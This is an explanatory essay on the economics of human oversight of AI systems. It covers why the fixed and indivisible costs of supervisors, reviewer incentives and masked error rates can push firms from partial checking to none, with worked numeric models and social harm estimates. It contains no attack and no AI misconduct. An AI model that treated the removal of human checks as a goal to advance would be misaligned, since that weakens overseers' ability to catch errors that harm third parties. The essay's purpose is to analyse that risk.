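# Why the cost of human oversight can push firms to remove human supervisors entirely

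## What keeping a human supervisor costs

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch, check or correct what the system does and have the power to change it. Examples include a person in a self-driving truck who is ready to take the wheel, a moderator who reviews posts that software has flagged, and a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own) before they run. The usual phrase for such a person is "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person guards against unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions. In machine learning, the person's corrections are used for further training.

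The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and official guidance tends to assume that a firm can choose how much oversight to pay for. In a checklist, for example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, asks for formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter methods where it is low.

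Lighter oversight may cost nearly as much as heavy oversight. A firm that keeps a driver in a truck has to pay for a whole driver, even if the driver rarely intervenes. A review desk that never closes needs staff for every shift, however few items it checks. If these fixed costs dominate, a firm that cuts its supervision in half saves much less than half the money, and it may do better to supervise everything or nothing. Partial oversight, meaning anything between a person on every unit of work and no person at all, would then be economically unstable, and firms would either pass through it on the way to removing the humans or avoid it from the start.

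### Approving, watching, or neither

A human supervisor can work in one of two arrangements. In the first, the person must approve each action before the system takes it. In the second, the system acts by default while the person watches and can step in. A third arrangement has no human supervisor.

The textbook labels are close to these but don't match them exactly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under heavy volume people start approving decisions without checking them. Monitoring keeps the system fast but relies on people staying attentive enough to notice rare errors. Reviewing overall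 performance scales well but catches harm to individuals late. This is probably best counted as a weak form of partial oversight, since the reviewer can still change the system.

A supervisor's task is separate from the number of machines the supervisor covers. Oversight is full when every truck has a person watching it, and partial when one person watches thirty cars or when a clerk must approve every payment above a certain sum but sees none of the smaller ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of partial oversight, with individual approval only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. This is sensible engineering, but whether a firm can afford it depends on the kind of costs it faces.

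### Fixed, variable and indivisible costs

Some costs of oversight are fixed, meaning they do not depend on how much work anyone checks. The EDPS checklist is a fair guide to what these costs cover. The law firm DLA Piper picks out a documented governance framework, trained users, escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators, appeal mechanisms and an analysis of causes after each failure. Some of these grow with volume (more decisions bring more appeals), but most have to exist before the first check, so a firm that reviews a hundred decisions a month needs much the same set as one that reviews a hundred thousand.

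The variable cost of oversight is the cost of checking one more item, mostly the reviewer's time. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), the case for an AI tool depends on the ratio of the cost of checking an output to the cost of producing it. Copying fields out of documents is tedious but quick to check, so a tool saves money there even if a person reviews every output. In work that is mostly judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so reviewing every output leaves little or no saving. If all oversight costs were variable, a firm doing such work could reduce them by checking less.

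An indivisible cost comes only in whole units, such as one driver per truck or one reviewer per shift. The table sorts the main costs by what happens to each when a firm with a single review desk checks half as much.

| Item | Kind of cost | Effect of halving the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, escalation and appeal procedures | Fixed | None |
| Review software and logs | Mostly fixed | Slight fall |
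| Management of the review team | Mostly fixed | None until the team itself shrinks |
| Design of the training course | Fixed | None |
| Recruiting and training each reviewer | Indivisible | None until the firm needs one reviewer fewer |
| Shift cover | Indivisible | None while the desk stays open |
| Waiting time between items | Follows from shift cover | Rises |
| Checks that a firm buys by the piece | Variable | Halves |

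Only the last row fits the assumption in the guidance. A firm can contract out some kinds of review at a price per item, and the contractor then pays for the rota and has to spread that cost over many clients.

A firm that stops having a person approve each of an agent's steps saves the reviewer's time during the task but still pays for much of the other verification work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes how that work moves to other stages. Someone must still decide beforehand what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. The system must still keep enough evidence for a person to notice when the work goes wrong. Afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair any damage.

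### One seat, day and night

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one supervisor on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for leave and sickness, it takes about five.

Prisons have calculated more carefully than most employers how many full-time employees each post requires, because a housing unit needs an officer at all hours, whether or not anything happens. Prison planners call this number the relief factor. ASCA (2014), an association of prison administrators, put it at 5.10 for a round-the-clock post in Nevada, whether shifts lasted eight hours or twelve. CGL Companies' *Staffing Analysis* (2023) found that Minnesota had planned on each officer filling a post for more than 1,600 hours a year, but the true figure was 1,460 after leave, training and breaks. A year has 8,760 hours, so at that rate a round-the-clock post takes six officers.

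Virginia's figure for the number of people needed per post has also risen. Earlier calculations gave between 5.13 and 5.19, while CGL Companies' *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024) gave 6.30, which meant another 1,353 staff for the same posts. One cause was long training combined with a large number of new officers. Turnover therefore makes training a recurring expense, because the firm keeps paying trainees who can't yet fill a post.

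The comparison with prison officers is imperfect, because someone who reviews software decisions may have shorter training and fewer absences. But the 4.2 figure applies to both jobs, since it is the 168 hours in a week divided by a 40-hour working week.

Suppose a firm keeps one reviewer on duty around the clock, which takes five people at $50,000 a year each, or $250,000 in total. These numbers are invented but plausible. If a check takes two minutes, the position can handle 30 an hour, or roughly 263,000 a year, at about 95 cents each. If the firm decides that a tenth of those checks would be enough, but items still arrive at all hours, it still needs all five people. The bill stays at $250,000, each check costs about $9.50, and the firm saves nothing until it eliminates the position.

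This result is weaker when decisions can wait or when the operation is large. Nevada needed only 1.21 employees to staff a post eight hours a day, five days a week, against 5.10 for one that never closed. A firm that can leave decisions until Monday morning, as it might with refunds but not with a car in traffic, therefore pays about a quarter as much for oversight. Size helps because a company with forty seats can close twenty of them and save close to half, so the indivisible cost of a single desk hardly matters. But a fleet of a thousand trucks with a person in every cab has a thousand indivisible costs, and growth does not help unless one person can look after several vehicles. This is an example of pooling, in which one group of supervisors serves many machines, sites or firms.

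### Where the argument comes from

The fixed-cost argument about oversight seems to have no single founding paper. It draws on labour economics, research on how people work with machines, and recent theory about AI.

In 1962 the American economist Walter Oi described labour as a "quasi-fixed" factor of production. Economists had usually treated wages as a cost that a firm can adjust freely. In the passages reprinted in *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (Glasner, 2016), Oi pointed out that a firm also pays to recruit and train each worker, and that this cost depends on how many people it hires and only indirectly on how much work they then do. In *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (1983), Oi credited the basic idea to J. M. Clark, who in 1923 had described specialised training as a kind of overhead. Oi restated the idea as a rule that a worker is worth hiring if the value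 of their extra output covers their wage plus a yearly share of the hiring and training cost.

Under Oi's rule, the fixed cost of hiring and training supervisors discourages a new firm from starting partial oversight but gives an established firm a reason to keep it. Say the wage is $40,000 and the yearly share of hiring and training is $8,000. A firm deciding whether to set up oversight needs each reviewer to prevent $48,000 worth of damage a year. A firm that has already trained its reviewers can't recover the $8,000, so on Oi's reasoning it will keep them as long as they prevent $40,000 worth. This incentive lasts at least until the reviewers leave and the firm has to train others. In Minnesota's prisons, 28 percent of officers left in 2022, and turnover that high would weaken the incentive fairly quickly.

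Firms tend to adjust their workforce abruptly. Hamermesh (1989), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, looked at monthly figures from individual plants and found that employment stayed the same after small shocks but changed sharply after large ones. Earlier research showed smooth changes because it added many plants together. The study did not cover supervisors of machines, but it suggests that their number may not fall gradually even if the need for them does.

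The second source of the cost argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Operators lose manual skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose faults when they don't use them, and an operator who must act fast has no feel for the state of the plant (manual operators used to come in up to half an hour early to acquire one). People also can't watch an uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour. Her remedies, which include alarms, regular practice at the controls and simulators, cost money. The most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator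 training". Better automation therefore reduces how often the supervisor acts, but it doesn't reduce the cost of keeping a competent one and may even raise it.

Bainbridge still expected substantial human involvement to continue, partly because automating some kinds of work would cost more than the product justified, and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

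Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) sets out a small economic model in which a human checker is worth paying when the expected gain from the errors caught exceeds the cost of checking. One improvement to an algorithm applies to millions of decisions, but a supervisor has to check them one at a time, so supervision comes to dominate the labour bill as the number of decisions grows. The model predicts that this variable cost will limit how many decisions a firm automates.

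Several papers from 2026 come close to the all-or-nothing claim. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a tiny difference in a worker's skill at checking can change the worker's best choice from checking carefully to not checking at all, even without a fixed cost. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate completely or not at all unless friction rises with each further step. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, find that firms may have to automate several tasks together when a product's quality depends on every task going well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the strongest claim, calling the present human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable", though their reasons have more to do with the supply of expert checkers than with rotas and seats.

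### What would count against it

The claim would be in doubt if competing firms kept partial oversight for years without a law requiring it. A pilot project is little evidence, because a firm may supervise a new system heavily for a while just to learn how it fails. A monopolist can keep costly supervisors because no rival can undercut it, and where a regulator requires a human, the firm may keep one only to comply. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive workflows. Banking is competitive, but banks answer to regulators for their errors, so this example is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears.

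Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) give a serious reason to expect firms to keep some people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, they argue that a mixture of people and machines is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it nears perfection, so a firm stops short and keeps people for the remaining work. Fitting their model to tasks that computer vision could do, they estimate that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate about 11 percent of the pay attached to those tasks, mostly through partial automation. However, the people in their model do the work left over by the machine, whereas a supervisor checks work the machine has done. Human time in the model also shrinks smoothly as accuracy improves, but a firm has to staff supervision in whole seats and whole shifts. When many firms share one AI service, automation in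 the model rises until only a small human share remains, and at that point whole seats and shifts start to become expensive.

Firms may remove supervisors for reasons other than their fixed cost, so removal alone does not confirm the fixed-cost argument. A firm may have found that its supervisors caught nothing important or made matters worse; as Axios notes, people are not always better judges than the machine. Such a firm would drop its supervisors even if it could buy oversight by the minute, and it might be right to. Evidence for the argument would be a firm that was willing to pay for a tenth of a supervisor's time but went without because it could only hire a whole supervisor.

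## When the costs lead to full supervision or none

Suppose a firm's AI system processes N items a year, such as invoices or insurance claims. The system gets a share p of them wrong, and every error that nobody catches costs the firm L. A human checker catches an error with probability q, the catch rate. Each check has a variable cost v, and keeping any checkers at all has a fixed cost F for the rota, the software and the managers.

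The following example uses invented numbers. N is 1,000,000, L is $200, q is 0.8, v is $1 and F is $500,000. The error rate p starts at 1 percent and falls as the system improves.

### If every item is equally risky

Suppose the firm can't tell risky items from safe ones and checks a share s of them at random. Compared with checking nothing, it gains

s × N × (q × p × L − v) − F

The amount in brackets is the average damage that one check prevents, minus the cost of the check. Because this amount is the same for every item, each further check adds to the gain if it is positive, and the firm should check everything. If it is negative, the firm should check nothing. Economists call a cheapest choice at one end of the range a corner solution, and one between the ends an interior solution. Here the cheapest choice is always a corner solution, even if F is zero.

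At an error rate of 1 percent, a $1 check prevents $1.60 of damage. Checking everything therefore gains $600,000, or $100,000 after the fixed cost F of $500,000. Checking half gains $300,000, which doesn't cover F. If F were zero, the firm would switch from checking everything to checking nothing as the error rate falls below 0.625 percent, where a check prevents exactly $1 of damage. With F at $500,000, it switches at about 0.94 percent.

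Quality-control statisticians have long known this all-or-none result from factory inspection. It holds even when inspectors make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. It can fail when checking one item reveals something about the others. This matters for AI because a firm that checks nothing doesn't know its error rate. In the example, 10,000 random checks would cost $10,000 and measure a 1 percent error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A firm that can buy checks individually may want them just to measure its error rate, even though they prevent little damage.

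*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* derives the same all-or-nothing result for AI agents, then adds a complication. An agent that builds on its own unreviewed mistakes does more harm per action as the unreviewed share grows, so partial review can be cheapest. If the basic harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, total cost is lowest when the agent takes 78 percent of its actions without review. By the same formula, a firm with a million actions a year and reviews at $1 each would save only about $21,000 by reviewing the other 22 percent instead of none. A fixed cost of review above that amount would make no review cheaper.

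### Ranking the items by risk

Firms can usually tell some risky items from safe ones, for instance by the size of a payment or the software's confidence score. Suppose a firm ranks its items from x = 0, the riskiest, to x = 1, the safest, and the item at rank x has an error rate of 2p(1 − x). The riskiest item is then wrong twice as often as the average one, and the safest is never wrong.

Checking the item at rank x prevents damage worth q × L × 2p(1 − x). The firm starts with the riskiest item, works down the list and stops where the next check would prevent damage worth exactly v. The share it checks is

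x* = 1 − v / (2 × p × q × L)

This is an interior solution. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first check prevents $3.20 of damage, and the firm stops after checking 69 percent of the items, which contain 90 percent of the errors. The checks cost $687,500 and prevent about $1,444,000 of damage, leaving about $756,000 before the fixed cost and $256,000 after it. With ranking, the firm's gain after the fixed cost is more than double what it would be if the firm checked everything.

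However, the stopping rule only determines how much the firm should check if it has checkers. Having them is worthwhile only if the total surplus, N × p × q × L × x*², exceeds F. The table shows how the firm's situation changes as its AI system improves. The last column assumes that ten such firms share one desk and split the $500,000 equally.

| Error rate | Share worth checking if F is zero | Surplus before fixed cost | Share checked by a firm paying $500,000 | Share checked if ten firms split $500,000 |
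|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 79% | $1,504,000 | 79% | 79% |
| 1.0% | 69% | $756,000 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.82% | 62% | $503,000 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.80% | 61% | $475,000 | None | 61% |
| 0.60% | 48% | $220,000 | None | 48% |
| 0.43% | 27% | $51,000 | None | 27% |
| 0.40% | 22% | $31,000 | None | None |
| 0.30% | None | $0 | None | None |

With no fixed cost, the firm would gradually check fewer items as the error rate fell, and would stop checking at an error rate of about 0.31 percent. With the fixed cost, it still checks 62 percent of its items at an error rate of 0.82 percent, but after a tiny further improvement it checks none. Ten firms sharing the cost keep checking until the error rate falls to about 0.43 percent, then drop abruptly from checking 27 percent of items to none.

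So a more accurate system can lead to more uncaught errors. Just above the threshold, the system makes about 8,180 errors a year, and the checkers catch 5,590 of them. Just below it, with no checkers, all 8,180 get through, about three times as many as when the checkers were there. The system's error rate would have to fall to roughly 0.26 percent to bring uncaught errors back to their previous level.

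The threshold also depends on how much of the fixed cost the firm can still avoid. Suppose $200,000 of the $500,000 is the yearly share of training and set-up that the firm has already paid for. By Oi's reasoning about quasi-fixed labour, a firm with checkers in place should compare the surplus with the remaining $300,000, and it would keep checking until the error rate fell to about 0.67 percent. A new competitor would start checking only if the error rate were at least 0.82 percent. Between those two rates, an older firm could therefore keep checking for years while a new firm with the same technology did not, until the older firm had to replace its staff.

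### When light checking survives

The abrupt stop at 62 percent depends on how risk is spread over the items. The example spreads it fairly evenly, so the firm has to check a lot of items to find most of the errors. Suppose all the errors fall in the riskiest tenth of the items, and the firm can identify them. At an average error rate of 0.8 percent, checking these 100,000 items would cost $100,000 and prevent $1,280,000 of damage. The surplus of $1,180,000 easily covers the fixed cost. This firm would keep checking a tenth of its items until the average error rate fell to about 0.38 percent. Ranking items well by risk can therefore help keep partial oversight worthwhile as much as sharing a desk can, and probably for less money.

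The firm should rank checks by their expected saving, which depends on the probability of an error, what the error would cost and how good the reviewer is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads fields out of financial documents: review a field only if its probability of error exceeds the probability of error after review plus the ratio of review cost to loss. With a $1 review, a $200 loss and a 0.2 percent error rate after review, the firm should review only fields with more than a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong. Using one confidence threshold for every field is generally wasteful, since an error in an account number may cost far more than one in a street name.

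*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) considers a system that sorts cases into yes and no and has a fixed budget for human review. The system accepts cases with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the middle band to people. The best band is centred on a score of 0.5, where the system is least certain. The reviewers in this framework never make mistakes, which makes review look somewhat better than it is. More importantly, the framework takes the review budget as given, whereas a fixed cost affects whether a firm sets one at all.

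A firm can also check every item lightly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing drafts written by AI, counting three minutes for looking up one line of a draft and ten hours for an uncaught error. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup therefore gave almost a third of the benefit in a ninth of the time. If 2 percent of drafts are faulty, one lookup per draft takes less time overall, including time lost to errors, than either none or nine, but it saves less than a minute per draft over the better of those two. At 5 percent, it saves about four minutes.

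This is a good objection to the all-or-none result because it doesn't require the firm to know which drafts are risky. But saving less than a minute per draft would cover little of the cost of a desk. A firm with 10,000 drafts a year and a 2 percent fault rate would save about 140 hours, less than one month of one employee's time. The catch rates are also rough, because the test used only 25 faulty drafts at each number of lookups. An AI reviewer, moreover, doesn't need to be staffed in shifts.

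Some models produce partial oversight by assuming that each additional unit costs more than the last. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) makes the cost rise with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort on one type of task quadruples its cost. The cheapest plan then spreads oversight over many tasks, whereas with a constant cost per unit it would concentrate oversight on the tasks with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

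The cost of each additional check can realistically rise when a team is busy. In *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on a check delays other work waiting for the same reviewer. The reviewer should therefore check only drafts whose risk exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. The same team can have more than one equilibrium, including a congested one in which it checks only the riskiest drafts. When a review desk has spare capacity, however, the next check costs almost nothing because the firm has already paid the reviewer, and the expensive step is opening or closing the desk.

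A quality target can also prevent a firm from dropping its reviewers. In Azevedo's example, an AI system is right 55 percent of the time, reviewers correct 65 percent of the errors in the work they check, and the firm must deliver work that is 80 percent correct. It then has to review at least 85 percent of the output. If the system were right 70 percent of the time, the firm would have to review about 51 percent, and it would need no review once the system met the target by itself. Oversight declines gradually as the system improves because the firm must meet the target whatever the fixed cost. A customer's contract could impose such a target, but a firm that set its own could also abandon it.

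### One person for each machine

The cost of supervision can also be indivisible because a person has to stay with one machine for the whole job. Automating 90 percent of a trip then saves almost no wages, since the person must still be there for the other 10 percent, while automating the whole trip saves the entire wage.

In a hypothetical example, a worker costs $300 for a ten-hour trip. The AI costs $60 a trip if it handles nine hours and $200 if it handles all ten, so the last hour is much more expensive to automate than the others.

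| Cost per trip | No automation | 90% automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | $0 | $60 | $200 |
| Wages, if the firm pays only for the hours it needs | $300 | $30 | $0 |
| Total | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Wages, if one person must stay throughout | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Total | $300 | $360 | $200 |

Partial automation is the cheapest choice if the firm can hire a worker for one hour, but the most expensive if it must pay the worker for the whole trip. If full automation cost $400 instead of $200, a firm that had to pay for the whole trip would keep the worker and buy no automation, while a firm that could hire by the hour would still automate 90 percent. Having to pay for the whole trip can therefore either delay automation or lead the firm to automate fully, depending on the cost of automating the last 10 percent.

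Other firms may automate related tasks together because of how people learn. In the model of *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group has little or no effect on output, since workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks brings a larger gain, because the firm can then use the automation fully. For oversight, this suggests that supervisors may have to keep doing work the machine could do to stay competent, which reduces the saving from partial automation.

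The firm can avoid the second total in the table if the person doesn't have to stay with one machine. For instance, one remote worker might help many vehicles, which would lower the wage per trip, though not to zero. As with the review desk, the firm would then need enough work to justify a shift.

### When near-perfect accuracy costs too much

Li and colleagues offer the strongest opposing model. They expect partial automation to last because near-perfect accuracy is so expensive. In their model, a firm stops improving its AI when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than it would save in wages.

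Their central step is to convert the AI's accuracy into human time saved. They measure how uncertain the right answer is before anyone looks at a case, how uncertain it is after the AI has looked, and how uncertain a competent worker would normally leave it. The share of labour saved is the uncertainty the AI removes divided by the uncertainty the worker would have removed. If the AI removes nine tenths of what the worker would have, the firm pays for a tenth of the human time. They justify this with psychology experiments in which people take longer to choose when the answer is more uncertain.

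To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, varying its size, the amount of data, the training time and the number of categories. A small system could replace about 80 percent of the labour in a task with two categories but only 35 percent in one with 500. A larger system raised these figures to 91 and 75 percent. They then combined the cost estimates with data on 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work.

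Measured by pay, a single firm would automate about 11 percent of these tasks, 8.4 percentage points partially and 2.4 fully. The rest stays with people because the savings don't cover the cost of development. Cheaper engineering would raise the share worth automating. In the model, engineering alone costs about $3.5 million over five years, a figure based on a single IBM project.

If the whole economy shared each AI system, automation would cover 99.6 percent of the pay, and 95.8 percent would come from tasks that the AI did entirely by itself. Partial automation makes up most of what a lone firm automates, but it is a small part of the total in both estimates. Most of the work is fully human when each firm pays for its own AI and fully automated when all firms share one. This pattern results from fixed costs, which Li and colleagues assign to the AI.

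Unlike the fixed-cost model, their model assumes that human time is perfectly divisible. In the table above, that assumption accounts for the difference between $30 and $300 in wages. Where firms in the same industry group share a system and choose partial automation, the AI does on average 93.4 percent of the visual part of the task. If that part had filled a worker's 40-hour week, about 2.6 hours of work would remain. A firm that must keep someone available all week saves very little by automating that much, and its next step is to eliminate the position.

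But Li and colleagues are probably right about many ordinary jobs. A zoologist who spends less time identifying animals in photographs can do other work, and the identification that remains doesn't need a separate employee. Human time is close to divisible in such a job, but much less so when someone's whole job is to watch a machine or cover a shift. Their argument is therefore stronger for workers who use AI than for people who supervise it, and supervisors may be most likely to keep their jobs if they also have other duties.

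Sharing has opposite effects in the two models. Firms that share an AI system each pay less for accuracy and automate more, whereas sharing a review desk makes oversight cheaper, so firms keep it longer. Selling AI as a service is already a large business, so the sharing that favours full automation is further along than shared review.

### What happens when the last human task can go

The models so far hold wages constant. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, studies how automation affects the value of human work across an economy. The model divides a task into two parts, both necessary. People and machines can replace each other within each part, but more of one part can't make up for a lack of the other.

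If machines can do only one of the two parts, better machines make people more valuable. Human work on the other part becomes the bottleneck, wages rise, and labour's share of income approaches 100 percent. If machines can do both parts, the effect eventually reverses and labour's share falls towards zero, because people and machines have changed from complements, which raise each other's value, into substitutes. Gans and Goldfarb also find, in their own model, that partial automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining tasks more valuable.

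If checking is one of the two parts, Growiec's result implies that better machines make human checkers more valuable as long as machines can't check their own work, and that this changes suddenly when they can. But the result depends on checking being essential, meaning that nothing gets produced without it. A firm with an unsupervised AI system still produces invoices, only with more uncaught errors. Checking is essential in Growiec's sense only if a law forbids unchecked work or an insurer or customer refuses it.

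Catalini and colleagues describe a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They write it as

verification cost = wage × time until the truth is known / experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good choice. Experienced people can judge results sooner, but they also charge more, and their pay can rise faster than their speed. A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage, and verifies the work only when it can afford to. With enough computing power, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate approaches 100 percent, but the share that people can afford to verify does not. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive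 to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to become harder to staff. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the supply of future checkers. Meanwhile, today's experts record their judgements in data that can be used to train AI systems to replace them. The formula probably overstates the cost of a long wait for a result, since a checker can do other work in the meantime. They defend the formula by arguing that the checker remains responsible until the result is known.

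Cheaper automation doesn't by itself make a check less worthwhile. Under the stopping rule, the firm compares the cost of a check with the damage it prevents, regardless of what the item cost to produce. Cheap production can even make checking more worthwhile, because it increases the number of items over which the firm spreads its fixed cost. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the firm in the example drops its checkers if it handles one million items a year but keeps them if it handles two million, because the surplus rises to about $951,000.

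The danger that Catalini and colleagues describe appears when the extra volume raises the price of human checking. If each check cost $1.50 instead of $1, the surplus on two million items would fall to about $439,000 and the firm would drop its checkers again. Competition also pushes firms to drop checkers. When an item costs $10 to produce, a rival that skips a $1 check can charge about 9 percent less. When it costs 10 cents, the rival can charge about 91 percent less, and customers who can't see the difference in quality may well choose the cheaper item.

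### Efficient removal and premature removal

Removing the checkers is sometimes the right choice for everyone. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the firm in the example saves about $25,000 a year by closing the desk. About 5,400 more errors get through, but preventing them would cost more than the damage they do. If $200 covers all the harm from an error, keeping the checkers would waste money that could prevent more harm elsewhere.

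The case for removal is stronger if human involvement makes the work worse. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated tasks of varying complexity done by people, by machines and by both together. In complex tasks the combination could be the most valuable, but only if people and machines improved each other's work. Otherwise it could be worth less than either alone, because the firm paid for both and gained too little in performance. Because these are simulations, they show that a human supervisor can be a bad investment, but not how often this happens. The example above also assumes that checkers catch 80 percent of errors however rare errors become, which is optimistic because people find it hard to stay attentive to rare events.

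A firm can also remove its checkers by mistake, if it judges the AI by work that people have already corrected. Azevedo calls this masking. In one example, the system is right 67 percent of the time, but 90 percent of the work is right after human correction, so the system looks about a third more competent than it is. The invoice firm could easily make this mistake. At a true error rate of 1 percent, its checkers reduce the errors in finished work to about 0.28 percent. A manager who took this for the system's own error rate would conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile even with no fixed cost. To avoid this, the firm has to record the system's output before anyone corrects it.

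External harm, which is damage to other people that the firm doesn't pay for, leads firms to remove checkers too early even when they measure everything correctly. Suppose each uncaught error costs the firm $200 and other people another $200. When the full $400 is counted, checking is worth its cost until the error rate falls to about 0.41 percent. The firm counts only its own $200, so it stops checking at 0.82 percent. In this model, a firm that pays for half the damage always stops at twice the error rate that is best for society, and a firm that pays for a quarter stops at four times that rate.

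At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the firm closes the desk to save $25,000 a year, and other people suffer about $1,080,000 of additional harm. Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem across the economy, where firms keep the gains from unverified AI and spread the risk over everyone else. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. In their model, it grows with the amount of AI work, the share that nobody verifies, and how far the AI departs from what people intended. Making firms liable for the damage would change the calculation, provided the victims could find out who caused it.

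Without fixed costs, external harm would still be a problem, but a smaller one. The firm at 0.8 percent would check 61 percent of its items, while checking 80 percent would be best for society. The extra unchecked items would be relatively safe, and society would lose about $98,000 a year. With the $500,000 fixed cost, the firm checks nothing, including the riskiest items, and society loses about $1,160,000 a year compared with the best level of checking.

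## Why attention costs more as the machine gets better

The invoice example assumes that the catch rate stays at 80 percent however rare errors become, which is probably its most generous assumption. Careful checking takes effort, and a manager usually can't see whether a reviewer who clicked "approve" read the document first. The rarer the errors, the less reason the reviewer has to read it. This pressure would exist even if firms could buy oversight by the minute instead of filling whole seats on a rota.

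In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School model a firm that wants a person to inspect the output of an AI system that fails rarely but unpredictably. The firm pays that person according to the accuracy of the result. The pay needed to keep the person inspecting rises as the AI improves, so the firm may give up a combination of human and AI that would have produced the best work. Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It can limit or delay its use of the better AI, choose a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it, or remove its supervisors and accept occasional failures from an AI working alone.

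### What a bonus has to cover

As before, p is the AI's error rate and q is the catch rate, but now only a reviewer who makes an effort achieves q, and one who makes no effort catches nothing. The reviewer earns a bonus b whenever the finished item is correct. Without effort, that happens with probability 1 − p. With effort, it happens with probability 1 − p(1 − q). Effort therefore raises the chance of a bonus by p × q, and it pays only if

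b × p × q ≥ c

where c is what the effort costs the reviewer. The smallest bonus that works is c / (p × q), which grows as 1/p. (If a careless reviewer would catch some errors anyway, q stands for the gain in detection.)

Suppose the reviewer values the effort of checking an item at 40 cents and q is 0.8. The bonus then has to be $50 per item at an error rate of 1 percent and $500 at 0.1 percent. The firm pays it on almost every item, because almost every item is correct even if nobody reads it. The $50 bonus makes sense only if an uncaught error costs the firm more than about $6,200. At 0.1 percent, that threshold rises to about $625,000, because the bonus is ten times as large and each check prevents a tenth as many errors.

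Few employers pay reviewers this way, and a fine works differently from a bonus. If the AI made errors on 1 percent of items and the reviewer had to pay $50 for each one missed, a careful reviewer would expect to lose only 10 cents per item. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the fine would have to be $500, but the expected loss would still be 10 cents. The firm could cover the reviewer's effort and risk with about 50 cents per item, however good the AI became.

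The paradox therefore depends on a floor under pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that the payment for an item can never be negative. This is realistic for someone who earns 50 cents an item and couldn't pay a $500 fine, but less so for a doctor or an airline pilot, who could lose a career over one mistake. The incentive problem is probably worst among low-paid reviewers who can easily find similar work.

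### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

Yin and colleagues prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct items, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of verified items doesn't help, because a firm that verifies a tenth of the items has to make each bonus ten times as large.

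The paper then considers every rule that rewards accuracy, including targets and agreement between reviewers. Expected pay still has to grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the lower bound on that pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p becomes ten times as large, but its logarithm grows by only 50 percent.

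Even this second result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, while a firm can change the rule as its AI improves. Suppose the reviewer earns a bonus only if a whole batch is free of errors. At an error rate of 1 percent, a bonus of $89 for a batch of 100 items is enough to motivate careful review. A careful reviewer delivers an error-free batch 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a careless reviewer, and the firm pays the careful reviewer an average of about 73 cents per item. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the firm can offer $890 for a batch of 1,000 items and still pay about 73 cents per item.

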